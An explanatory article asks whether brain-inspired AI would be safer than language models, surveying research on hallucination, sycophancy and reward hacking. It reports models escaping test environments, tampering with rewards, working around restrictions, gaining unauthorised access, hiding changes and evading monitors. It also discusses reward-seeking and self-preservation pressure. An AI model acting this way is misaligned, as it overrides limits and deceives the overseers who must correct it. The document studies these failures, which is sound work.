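# Would AI built on human-like cognition be more stable and easier to align than large language models?

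## What is being compared, and what do stable and alignable mean?

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Developers train it to predict text and then train it further, often with images and with reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), until it works as an assistant or an agent. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models learn mostly from books, web pages, code and pictures that people have made. A child, by contrast, has a body, encounters the things that words stand for, learns cause and effect by pushing and dropping objects, and retains what it learns from one day to the next.

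Some researchers think this difference largely explains why language models are unreliable. They expect a system with a body, words tied to the world, causal models and lasting memory to behave more steadily and to be easier to align, meaning easier to give the goals its makers intend. Some critics answer that language models already acquire much of this. Others say these features would make a system more capable without changing its goals, and a few think a brain-like system would be more dangerous than a language model. People often conflate the question of whether language models lack these features with the question of whether having them makes a system safer, but answering yes to the first doesn't settle the second.

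### How developers make a language model

More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which divides the work into stages. The longest and most expensive is pre-training. The developer gathers a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

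$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. If the network gave the token that really came next a probability of 0.5, that token would add about −0.7 to the sum. With a probability of 0.01, it would add about −4.6. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to raise the total. The formula does not measure truth or helpfulness, and a falsehood that people often write is a good prediction. For one model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images.

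The result is a base model, which continues any text in a way that fits it. It tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats pre-training as insufficient for alignment. Developers therefore follow it with post-training. They may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several of the model's outputs. If more than one person judges the same output, the developer combines their rankings. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

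For mathematics and code a program can often check the answer, and no human ranking is necessary. The quantity to maximise is then the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(o,a) \,\right]$$

where $o$ is the model's response, $a$ is the known right answer and $r$ is the score that the checking program assigns. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to produce a long stretch of written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they reply.

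Developers then build the model into a larger system, such as an agent, which combines the model with tools (for example, a web browser, a computer interface and a store of notes) and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. In Anthropic's guide for developers, memory means notes that the agent stores outside the model and can consult in later sessions. *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that, by August 2026, Claude's stored memory spanned ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent product. Comparing a human-like system with "a text predictor" is therefore out of date, because companies stopped selling such systems some time ago.

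### Four features of human cognition

Different authors list different things that language models supposedly lack. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, name embodiment, symbol grounding, causality and memory as foundational problems that language models must overcome to reach general intelligence, by which they mean broad ability across many kinds of task.

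Embodiment means sensing an environment, acting on it and learning from what happens. Mumuni and Mumuni use the term broadly, so a robot, a character in a simulated world, or even a chatbot with a virtual body and some means of sensing and acting can count as embodied. Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, such as the link between the word "chair" and the chairs in a room.

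Causality, as a feature of a mind, means having a model of what causes what. Such a model helps a system predict the effects of actions, which knowing patterns alone may not. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down will not bring one. A system that has learned only the pattern can forecast the storm but may wrongly predict that pushing the needle would cause one. Memory, finally, is the storing and reuse of past experience. Mumuni and Mumuni set it somewhat apart because it mostly preserves and reorganises knowledge that a system obtained by other means.

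They expect the four concepts to work together. A body supplies experience, the experience gives words something to refer to, repeated interaction reveals causes, and memory stores all of this. They also call the concepts "algorithm-agnostic", meaning that engineers may implement them by any method. That makes the list easy to agree with but hard to test. An agent that keeps its memories in a text file and a network that spreads them over billions of weights both have memory, but a supervisor can read the file and correct a line in it. Any safety benefit from memory will therefore depend heavily on how engineers implement it.

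Most of the benefits in the survey are gains in ability, such as autonomy, understanding of context and continual learning. The one large moral claim concerns "embodied sentience", which Mumuni and Mumuni describe as the capacity to have subjective experiences and feel sensations. They hold that it lets an agent recognise the experiences of others and therefore act ethically, but they offer no test of this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their survey, which distinguishes general intelligence from "strong AI" and leaves consciousness and feeling to the latter. They count robot arms and avatars as embodied without showing that these feel anything. If feeling is what makes an agent moral, having such a body gives it no moral benefit. Even an agent that feels could recognise another's suffering without caring about it, as swindlers often do.

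### Three ways to obtain the features

An engineer can add the features to an existing language model. Mumuni and Mumuni mostly survey work of this kind: databases that a model can search, diagrams of cause and effect it can use, simulated worlds it can practise in, and robots it can steer. One of their examples, PaLM-E, is a language model fitted to a robot for kitchen tasks.

Another group wants to build a new architecture around the features. In *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) call the limits of language models "architectural, not parametric", meaning that they come from the design and adding more weights will not fix them. They argue that fine-tuning and human feedback refine a model's behaviour but leave the underlying token predictor unchanged. They wrote about models of the GPT-4.5 generation, and their unqualified claim that language models lack persistent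 memory and goal-directed behaviour does not fit the agents now on sale. Their claim about architecture may still hold, because one can argue that notes in an external file are a poor substitute for memory built into the design. Supporting that argument would now take evidence of how well each kind of memory works, which a list of missing parts cannot provide.

The most demanding way to build AI on human-like cognition would be to work out which learning algorithms the brain runs and write them in software. A looser kind of brain-inspired architecture copies the organisation of human or animal cognition, with separate parts for prediction, action and memory. A system can have all those parts without running any algorithm that a brain uses.

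Findings about one approach do not transfer easily to another. If an agent becomes erratic as its notes file grows, we learn little about how a memory modelled on the brain's would behave. Mumuni and Mumuni fall somewhere in between. They doubt that larger models and more data will be enough. They call for new designs that treat all four features as one system, though these would still be language models of a sort.

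### Stable, alignable, interpretable, controllable

People who call an AI "safe" may have any of several properties in mind, and four of them need separate names here.

A system is **stable** if it behaves in the same acceptable way when inputs, tasks or circumstances change, and continues to do so over long use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a basic form of instability in language models, which can give inconsistent answers to identical or similar inputs. The way a system organizes concepts can also be unstable. *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews work in which people's concepts kept much the same structure across tasks, languages and cultures, while the structure recovered from language models shifted with the task. Those models are now old, so the finding illustrates this kind of instability but may not hold for current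 models.

A system is **alignable** if its developers have a known method for giving it the goals they intend and can obtain evidence that it has those goals. Obtaining the evidence is harder. According to the same safety report, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

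A system is **interpretable** if its design lets people find out why it did something by examining its internal states. It is **controllable** if the people responsible for it can direct, correct or stop it.

AI systems often have one of these properties without the others. An operator can stop a language model by shutting down the computers it runs on without knowing why it gave a particular answer, so in that respect the model is controllable but not interpretable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September 2026, reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints, which is a gain in control. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling the contents of its own written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence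 that the model may be harder to monitor. Written reasoning gives only a partial view of a model's internal states, so this example concerns monitoring more than full interpretability. It still shows that one kind of progress can come with a loss of another kind, so a claim that a human-like feature makes AI "safer" should name the property it improves.

### Reward, and how it goes wrong

A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes and so determines what a system learns or plans to do. Some designers write it as a cost function to be minimised, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. In language models, the reward function shapes the weights during training, and the finished model runs without it, so people must infer from the model's behaviour what training has instilled. Other designs use the function each time the system chooses an action. People can then read the rule directly,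 though they may not foresee everything that would satisfy it.

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing code that passes a set of tests. The model can get the reward by writing a correct program, or by writing one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Both programs get the same reward because the developer measured whether the code passes the tests, which is easier to measure than whether it is correct.

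Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. A system trying to cure malaria and a system trying to sell more shoes will both get further if they stay in operation and have more money and computing power. A system can therefore seek to stay in operation even if its reward function doesn't include survival. To do so, it must plan some way ahead and represent its own situation well enough to predict how being switched off would affect its plans, and causal models and memory help with both.

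### Correcting beliefs and correcting goals

The features on the human-like list can change what a system believes about the world or what it pursues, and the case for safety depends on which. Suppose a kitchen-cleaning robot mixes bleach with an ammonia cleaner because it does not know that the two give off a toxic gas. A better causal model would fix this. Now suppose the robot's reward depends on how clean the floor looks to its camera, and it has learned to sweep crumbs under the refrigerator. A better causal model would not fix this, because the robot would only learn more exactly where the camera cannot see.

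The survey by Mumuni and Mumuni shows how easy it is to overlook the second problem. They want an embodied agent to have its own overarching goal, which would take priority over all its other goals, including explicit instructions from users. In their illustration, two agents stop unprompted to help the victims of a traffic accident, and the caption is written on the assumption that the agents' high-level goals already agree with human interests and values. To give a language model goals, they list methods such as written prompts, fine-tuning on chosen data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, all of which developers of ordinary language models already use. Giving the agent a body adds nothing to these methods here. If the overarching goal were slightly wrong, the agent would be harder to correct because it would put that goal above users' instructions.

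Beliefs and goals are not fully separate. A system could sincerely hold the goal "do not hurt anyone" and still do harm because it poorly understands what hurts people. Grounding might help by establishing what the goal refers to. Bodily needs raise a different issue, because a machine that has to regulate its own energy or temperature has a new goal, and its makers would have to ask whether they want it to pursue that goal when a person tries to switch it off.

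## What goes wrong in today's language models, and is a missing human feature the cause?

The case for human-like AI usually starts from what language models do badly. The models state falsehoods with confidence, agree with users who are wrong, score well without doing the task, and sometimes do things nobody asked for when they work as agents. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to missing parts of cognition. It argues that language models lack a grounded world model, a learned predictor of how the world changes that draws on sensing and acting, and that they therefore "frequently collapse into reward-hacking or sycophantic behaviors" when developers train them by reinforcement learning.

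The rival explanation is that the models do what their training rewards. If so, changing the reward should change the behaviour of the same network, and people, robots and game-playing programs should fail in similar ways under similar rewards. If a missing human feature causes a failure, new rewards should help little, and a system with the feature should resist the failure even under a badly chosen reward. Both causes can operate at once, and their relative importance varies from one failure to another.

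### Confident false statements

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain hallucinations in two parts, one for pre-training and one for post-training.

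The pre-training part relies on an imaginary sorting test. Half the items are valid statements from the training data, half are random plausible errors, and the task is to tell them apart. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability, and one can count a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. A model that almost never generated errors would do well. Where the sorting is hard, therefore, the model must generate errors:

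$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies as valid or erroneous ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pre-training. If the last two terms are negligible and the model misclassifies 10% of statements, at least 20% of its output will be wrong. Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern links a name to a date, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays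 wrong. These results assume error-free training data, so the errors in real data should raise the error rate further.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, which is more than zero however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer lost three points, the guess would average $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ points, and guessing would raise the average score only when $p$ was above 75%. They want to change the scoring of the main existing tests, and they expect little from adding a few tests for hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure from human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

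Rao and colleagues put more weight on grounding. A language model can write "This avocado is soft" without ever having pressed one. They argue that a brain that has learned physics through action can reject its own predictions when they break physical rules. That check might well stop a model from claiming that a ball rolled uphill by itself. It would not help with Kalai's birthday, dissertation titles or court citations, because nobody can learn these by handling objects.

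The analysis by Kalai and colleagues also does not depend on next-word prediction or on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They accept that a particular architecture can add errors of its own. But the same bound would apply to a brain-inspired network that learned the same distribution of text. Students have bodies, lasting memories and words grounded in experience, and they still bluff in exams when a blank answer scores zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of admitting doubt from hard experience outside school. A robot that suffered the consequences of its mistakes might learn this too, but a text-only model could also learn it from tests that deduct points for wrong answers.

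It is less clear whether models can tell when they are guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a way for users to rate a model's reliability, cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Where the network does contain a usable signal of doubt, the model mainly lacks an incentive to act on it.

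*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* attributes to Xu and colleagues a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. The proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer as a hallucination, and it applies to models that a computer can run. A simulated brain would also be such a model, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one to a language model.

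### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is directly linked to training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then passes those preferences on to the model.

A grounded world model could help when a language model has no firm view and adopts the user's. If a user insists that two small nails will hold a heavy shelf, a system with a good grasp of loads has grounds to disagree. But a system can correctly predict that the shelf will fall and still agree with the user, if agreement gets a higher rating. People have bodies and understand cause and effect well, and they still flatter those in power. A more accurate model of the listener would probably make a system's flattery more effective.

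### Reward hacking by agents that act

Agents that act in a world also hack their rewards, which is evidence against the idea that language models do so because they lack contact with one. The best-known example of reward hacking is a program that played a boat-racing game and found it could score more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race. In another case, which OpenAI described in 2017, people watched a simulated robot through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

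Such agents lack the rich, separate world model that Rao and colleagues propose, so these cases refute only the simpler claim that acting in a world is enough. But better prediction would not have fixed the behavior of the boat or of the robot that sweeps crumbs under the refrigerator. A planner that predicted the game perfectly would have found the same loop, perhaps sooner.

Experiments that change the training but keep the same network give more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a large model on 80 real reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with automatic scoring) that the company knew were open to cheating. Anthropic then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the computer systems. The trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked simulated infrastructure belonging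 to others. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model from before this training too, and that version misbehaved less. Both versions had the same architecture, and neither had a body or a grounded world model. Anthropic adds that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

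Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered reward hacking while training a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which made the reward harder to hack. False alarms stayed low only when they also included targets with no hidden bad behaviour. They fixed much of the problem by changing the scoring and the mix of cases, without giving the auditor any new cognitive faculty.

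### When the model works out what the grader wants

The boat program had no concept of reward. Current language models can know a good deal about how developers train them, which makes another failure possible. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls it reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. A model that declines to cheat only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its behaviour looks fine until it concludes that nobody is checking.

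In ordinary tests such a model is hard to tell from an honest one, because graders mostly reward what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and blog posts, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or the company's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. For a feature $f$ of the model's work, they measured

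$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the feature appears, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. In the first term the grader wants $f$ and the other party wants its opposite, and in the second they have changed places. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

Most of the features were coding style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers needed two parties with opposing preferences because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that others shared it. To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method identified the right party every time on short programming tasks.

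They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. An early copy broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The coding tasks also showed an upward trend, though its strength varied.

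Højmark and colleagues claim this result only for the kinds of task they tested, and companies normally add safety training before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So this kind of training can make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't always. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why the results differed.

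One possible cause of reward-seeking is varied training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The habit of asking what the grader will check helps in both coding and chemistry tasks, while a trick for fooling one coding test doesn't help in chemistry. Adding more kinds of task therefore gives the model less practice at each narrow trick and more at the general habit. In a toy model of the same idea, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough.

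This works against Rao and colleagues' explanation, at least for reward-seeking, where a better world model is part of the problem. A system needs some model of its grader before it can try to please that grader, and Højmark and colleagues expect models that understand their own situation better to discover the strategy more easily. An engineer who raised a human-like agent in hundreds of environments and trained it by reward would be supplying the varied training that is a risk under the framework.

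### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude did on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It classed most of them as "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

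A missing human feature seems most plausible as a cause in the Philadelphia case, described in the same article. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Rao and colleagues argue that language models lack a sense of agency and responsibility because they have no proper means of control. Claude might have filled in the form without considering that it involved real detectives and a bereaved family. But its instructions were to act on whatever page came up, which explains a good part of what it did.

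A missing human feature explains the workarounds less well. A model that uses a link shortener to get past a limit has to represent the limit and predict what will defeat it. Anthropic has also published case studies in which agents altered records and hid a code change, and hiding something requires some ability to predict what a reviewer would see. Training that scores only the finished task does little to reward a model for stopping at an obstacle, and Anthropic responded to the October cases by modifying its training.

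Anthropic's account of three earlier incidents, which it reported in July, includes both explanations. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run by an outside company. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic suspected that the models explained away signs that the systems were real, and also faulted them for pursuing a narrow goal recklessly. A more accurate picture of its surroundings could correct a model's mistaken belief that everything is simulated, but it would not help with a model that saw the systems were real and carried on. As of August, the company had not established how much the models had understood.

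### Failures of reasoning

Some of the critics' evidence concerns ability. Rao and colleagues report that models which reason in writing generalise poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. They also report that these models fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Other critics cite PlanBench, a collection of planning problems such as restacking blocks. These criticisms rest on models from 2025 and earlier, whose low scores are poor evidence about models on sale now.

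In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that public models succeed half the time on some software-related tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This makes it hard to argue that such systems cannot reason through many steps. Critics may still be right that the models' abilities are uneven. Developers can score software automatically, so the models' strengths partly reflect how they were trained.

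When a language model fails the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with many disks, the cause may be errors in writing out a long list of moves rather than the lack of a plan. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. A model that used the right method but got one move in a thousand wrong would write out the ten-disk solution without error only about 36% of the time. Most people would make mistakes too. A model with access to a programming tool can write a few lines of code that print every move, which suggests that it can work out the method.

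### How to tell architecture from training

The experiments by Anthropic and by Rosu and Wang changed the training but not the architecture. They show that training can cause and reduce these failures, but they cannot rule out that the architecture contributes. To find out, researchers would have to train two systems, only one with the proposed feature, on the same data with the same reward and a similar amount of computation, and count the failures in each.

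Such a comparison is difficult because adding a feature often adds new data too. A robot, for example, gets data from sight and touch that a text model lacks. Researchers would therefore need a further control, an ordinary network trained on the robot's recordings. If that network did as well as the robot, the data would explain the improvement. If the network kept failing under every sensible reward, including rewards that penalise the failure, and the system with the feature did not, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

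Reward hacking is a harder test of the feature. Researchers would give both systems a reward with a known loophole, make sure both could find it, and see which used it. Rao and colleagues' explanation implies that the system with a grounded world model would use it less often.

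## How would a brain-inspired architecture differ from a language model?

A language model uses one network both to represent the world and to produce behaviour. The same weights store what it knows about avocados and determine what it writes when someone asks for one. Rao and colleagues trace many failures of language models to missing parts of cognition. They would divide the work among several networks, in roughly the arrangement they see in the mammalian brain. They start from predictive coding, a theory of how the brain perceives, and add actions, a hierarchy and a memory for events.

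### Predictions go down, errors come up

According to predictive coding, the brain uses an internal model of the world to predict upcoming sensory input. The areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, form a hierarchy in which higher areas represent more abstract things. In vision, the lowest areas respond to edges and the highest to whole objects. Each area sends the area below it a prediction of that lower area's activity. The lower area sends back the error, which is the difference between its predicted and actual activity.

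The brain uses these errors for both inference and learning. Within a fraction of a second, they correct its estimate of what is in front of it (inference). More slowly, they change the strengths of its connections so that later predictions improve (learning). The size of a correction depends on how reliable the prediction and the senses are. Suppose a person in a dim kitchen expects a cup to be 10 cm from the edge of the table, and a glance suggests 14 cm. If the glance has three times the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the expectation, the best estimate is

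$$10 + \frac{1}{1+3}\,(14-10) = 11 \text{ cm}$$

With the light on, the glance would be more reliable and the estimate would move closer to 14.

Language models learn from prediction errors too, but developers train them by backpropagation, an algorithm that measures the error at the network's output and works back through every layer to find how much each weight contributed. In predictive coding, every level has its own error, so a connection can change using only nearby information, which is more plausible for a brain. A language model can also use a long window of earlier tokens, while the cortex has to condense the past into its current state.

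Engineers have struggled to train large networks with the brain-like learning rule. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, stably trained networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), nobody yet knows whether the rule can train a standard transformer, and it would need different hardware to compete with backpropagation. The proposal by Rao and colleagues does not depend on this rule, and it copies the arrangement of the brain's parts more than the brain's learning algorithm. Its predicting networks could be transformers, and Rao, Gklezakos and Sathish (2022), in *Active Predictive Coding*, trained an early version by backpropagation.

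### Separate networks for predicting and acting

The original theory had little to say about movement. Rao (2024), in *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex*, gives each area of the cortex a pair of networks and calls the result active predictive coding:

$$\hat{s}_t = f_s(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = f_a(\hat{s}_t)$$

The state network $f_s$ predicts the next state of the world, $\hat{s}_t$, from the previous state and action. The policy network $f_a$ chooses an action $a_t$ that suits the current goal. When it issues the action, it also sends the state network a copy, which neuroscientists call an efference copy. The state network uses the copy to predict the next sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and corrects its estimate of the state. The policy network then uses the corrected estimate to choose the next action.

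Rao and colleagues illustrate the design with a trip to the grocery store for ripe avocados. A robot with these two networks would press an avocado gently, and the state network would use its copy of that command to predict that the fruit would give slightly. If the fingertips met a hard surface instead, the error would change the estimate to "unripe" and the policy network would direct the hand to another fruit.

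There is good evidence that brains do something similar. In one experiment that Rao describes, mice learned that pushing a lever produced a tone. When the researchers left the tone out, many neurons in the auditory cortex still fired, starting about 200 milliseconds before the movement and peaking around the time the tone should have come. This supports the theory as an account of mouse brains, but engineers would still have to test what the same arrangement does in a machine.

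When developers fine-tune a language model on human feedback, they change the same weights that store what it has learned about the world. Rao and colleagues object that the model then no longer represents its data faithfully. If the policy and world model were separate networks, developers could retrain the policy without changing the world model, so correcting the system's behaviour would not distort its beliefs. But the policy network would still learn whatever behaviour earned the most reward, and the proposal offers no new way to choose the reward function.

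### A hierarchy with a memory at the top

Nobody plans a shopping trip as a sequence of muscle movements. The design therefore repeats the pair of networks at several levels, and each level sets the functions of the level below:

$$\theta_s = H_s(R), \qquad \theta_a = H_a(A)$$

Here $R$ is the higher level's state and $A$ is its action. $H_s$ and $H_a$ are hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of other networks. They produce $\theta_s$ and $\theta_a$, the weights of the lower state and policy networks. On the trip, the higher state "in the car" would create a lower network that predicts what turning the wheel does, and the higher action "drive to the store" would create a policy for steering there. After parking, the higher action "walk to the entrance" would replace that policy with one for walking. The lower level runs until it reaches its subgoal, runs out of time or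 meets an error it cannot resolve, and then control returns to the level above. The system could reuse the driving policy to go to work.

The brain's hippocampus sits at the top of this hierarchy and stores memories of particular events, called episodes. An artificial version would hold on to the goal of buying ripe avocados while the lower levels dealt with traffic. Rao and colleagues suggest using prediction errors to select what to keep, so the system might also record an unexpected change, such as the store moving its fruit. It could later replay such episodes to continue its training. Commercial agents already write notes for later sessions, so the main new feature would be how the system selects memories and learns from them.

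### Where a language model would fit

Rao and colleagues would keep language models. In one of the two roles they propose, a language model could become a state network, alongside others for vision, touch and body position, with its own policy network to control which tokens it produces. Its predictions would then depend on what the other networks detected, so the touch network could influence a sentence about softness.

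Engineers could instead attach the world model, policy networks and memory to an existing language model from an outside company. The world model would send the language model compact summaries of the situation. The language model would handle conversation, tool calls and high-level reasoning, and the added parts would handle prediction and control in the physical world. This protects existing investment in language models, but it also brings in their learned habits, such as sycophancy.

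### The safety claims and the tests

The 2025 article is a perspective that argues for a research programme and reports no new experiments. Its main safety claims depend on different parts of the design, and there is little evidence for them.

| Claimed benefit | Proposed mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hallucinations | Comparison of predictions with outcomes; rejection of predictions that violate physics | Early signs of better physical reasoning in language models with added world models |
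| Less reward hacking and sycophancy | A grounded world model | No direct test |
| A sense of agency and responsibility | A separate policy network that learns the consequences of its actions | Navigation in small simulated buildings; no test of responsibility |
| Easier interpretation | A hierarchy of parts and subgoals | Division of small images into parts; no test of whether people can explain failures |

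The 2022 experiments used a two-level model. In the vision task, Rao and colleagues had it look at small patches of an image, one after another, and reconstruct the whole. The images were handwritten digits and items of clothing, 28 pixels on a side, and characters from 50 alphabets, 32 pixels on a side. The model's error was about 25% lower than a one-level model's on digits and about 30% lower on unfamiliar characters, but the two did equally well on clothing. When the team set the error signal to zero after one glimpse, which cut the model off from the image, it filled in plausible strokes. This shows how an error signal ties predictions to an input. The signal is only available when there is an input to check against, so it would not catch a factual error such as a wrong birthday.

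In the navigation task, the agent moved through a simulated building on a grid, made of copies of two kinds of room. It got 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 0.1 for each move. It could cross the building with three high-level actions, where a simple planner needed 12 moves. When the researchers moved the goal, the agent adapted, while a conventional reinforcement-learning agent did worse and had not recovered after 500 episodes. This is a kind of stability, but the comparison favored the brain-inspired agent, because the conventional agent's network received only its current location as input and had to relearn its route whenever the goal moved. The researchers had also chosen the room types and the eight subgoals, and they left the high-level policy network for future work. Planning in a learned model could still make an agent safer, as the 2022 paper mentions, because the agent can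 discover in simulation that an action is disastrous without taking it.

Duan, Sathish and colleagues (2026) later extended the architecture to more tasks. They report in *Multi-Modal Natural Intelligence through Active Predictive Coding* that it can also infer the goal of a sentence and carry it out, and that it scales to "realistic environments". These results concern the architecture's abilities. Rangarajan and Rao (2026) write in *Hierarchical Active Inference Using Successor Representations* that scaling active inference, a closely related approach, to complex real-world problems has remained a challenge.

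A brain-inspired system may perform well for reasons other than its resemblance to a brain. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a small network with a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for details, an idea its developers took from the brain's different timescales. The network reportedly solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, measured 32% on hidden puzzles and considered that impressive for the model's size. Its report *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original, without any tuning and with less computation. A loop that fed the model's answer back for refinement mattered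 more, and a single extra pass added 13 points. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether the parts of active predictive coding reduce reward hacking or sycophancy.

### Thought before language

In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, distinguishes competence in language from the thinking that people do with it. Even GPT-2, a small, old language model, predicts activity in the brain's language areas well. But people also reason about causes, objects and other people's intentions, and infants and animals do some of this without language. Tenenbaum would therefore first build a system that models the world and other minds, then add language, following the order of child development.

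The models he has in mind are probabilistic programs, short pieces of code that describe how a situation might unfold and how likely each possibility is. A language model translates a description into such a program, which then does the reasoning. For example, someone tells the system that a table has tall stacks of red blocks near the centre and short stacks at the edge, and asks which colour will mostly fall if the table is bumped. The language model writes code for several tables that fit the description, a simulator bumps them, and the system averages the results. Its answers matched people's judgements almost as well as those of a similar model that worked from pictures.

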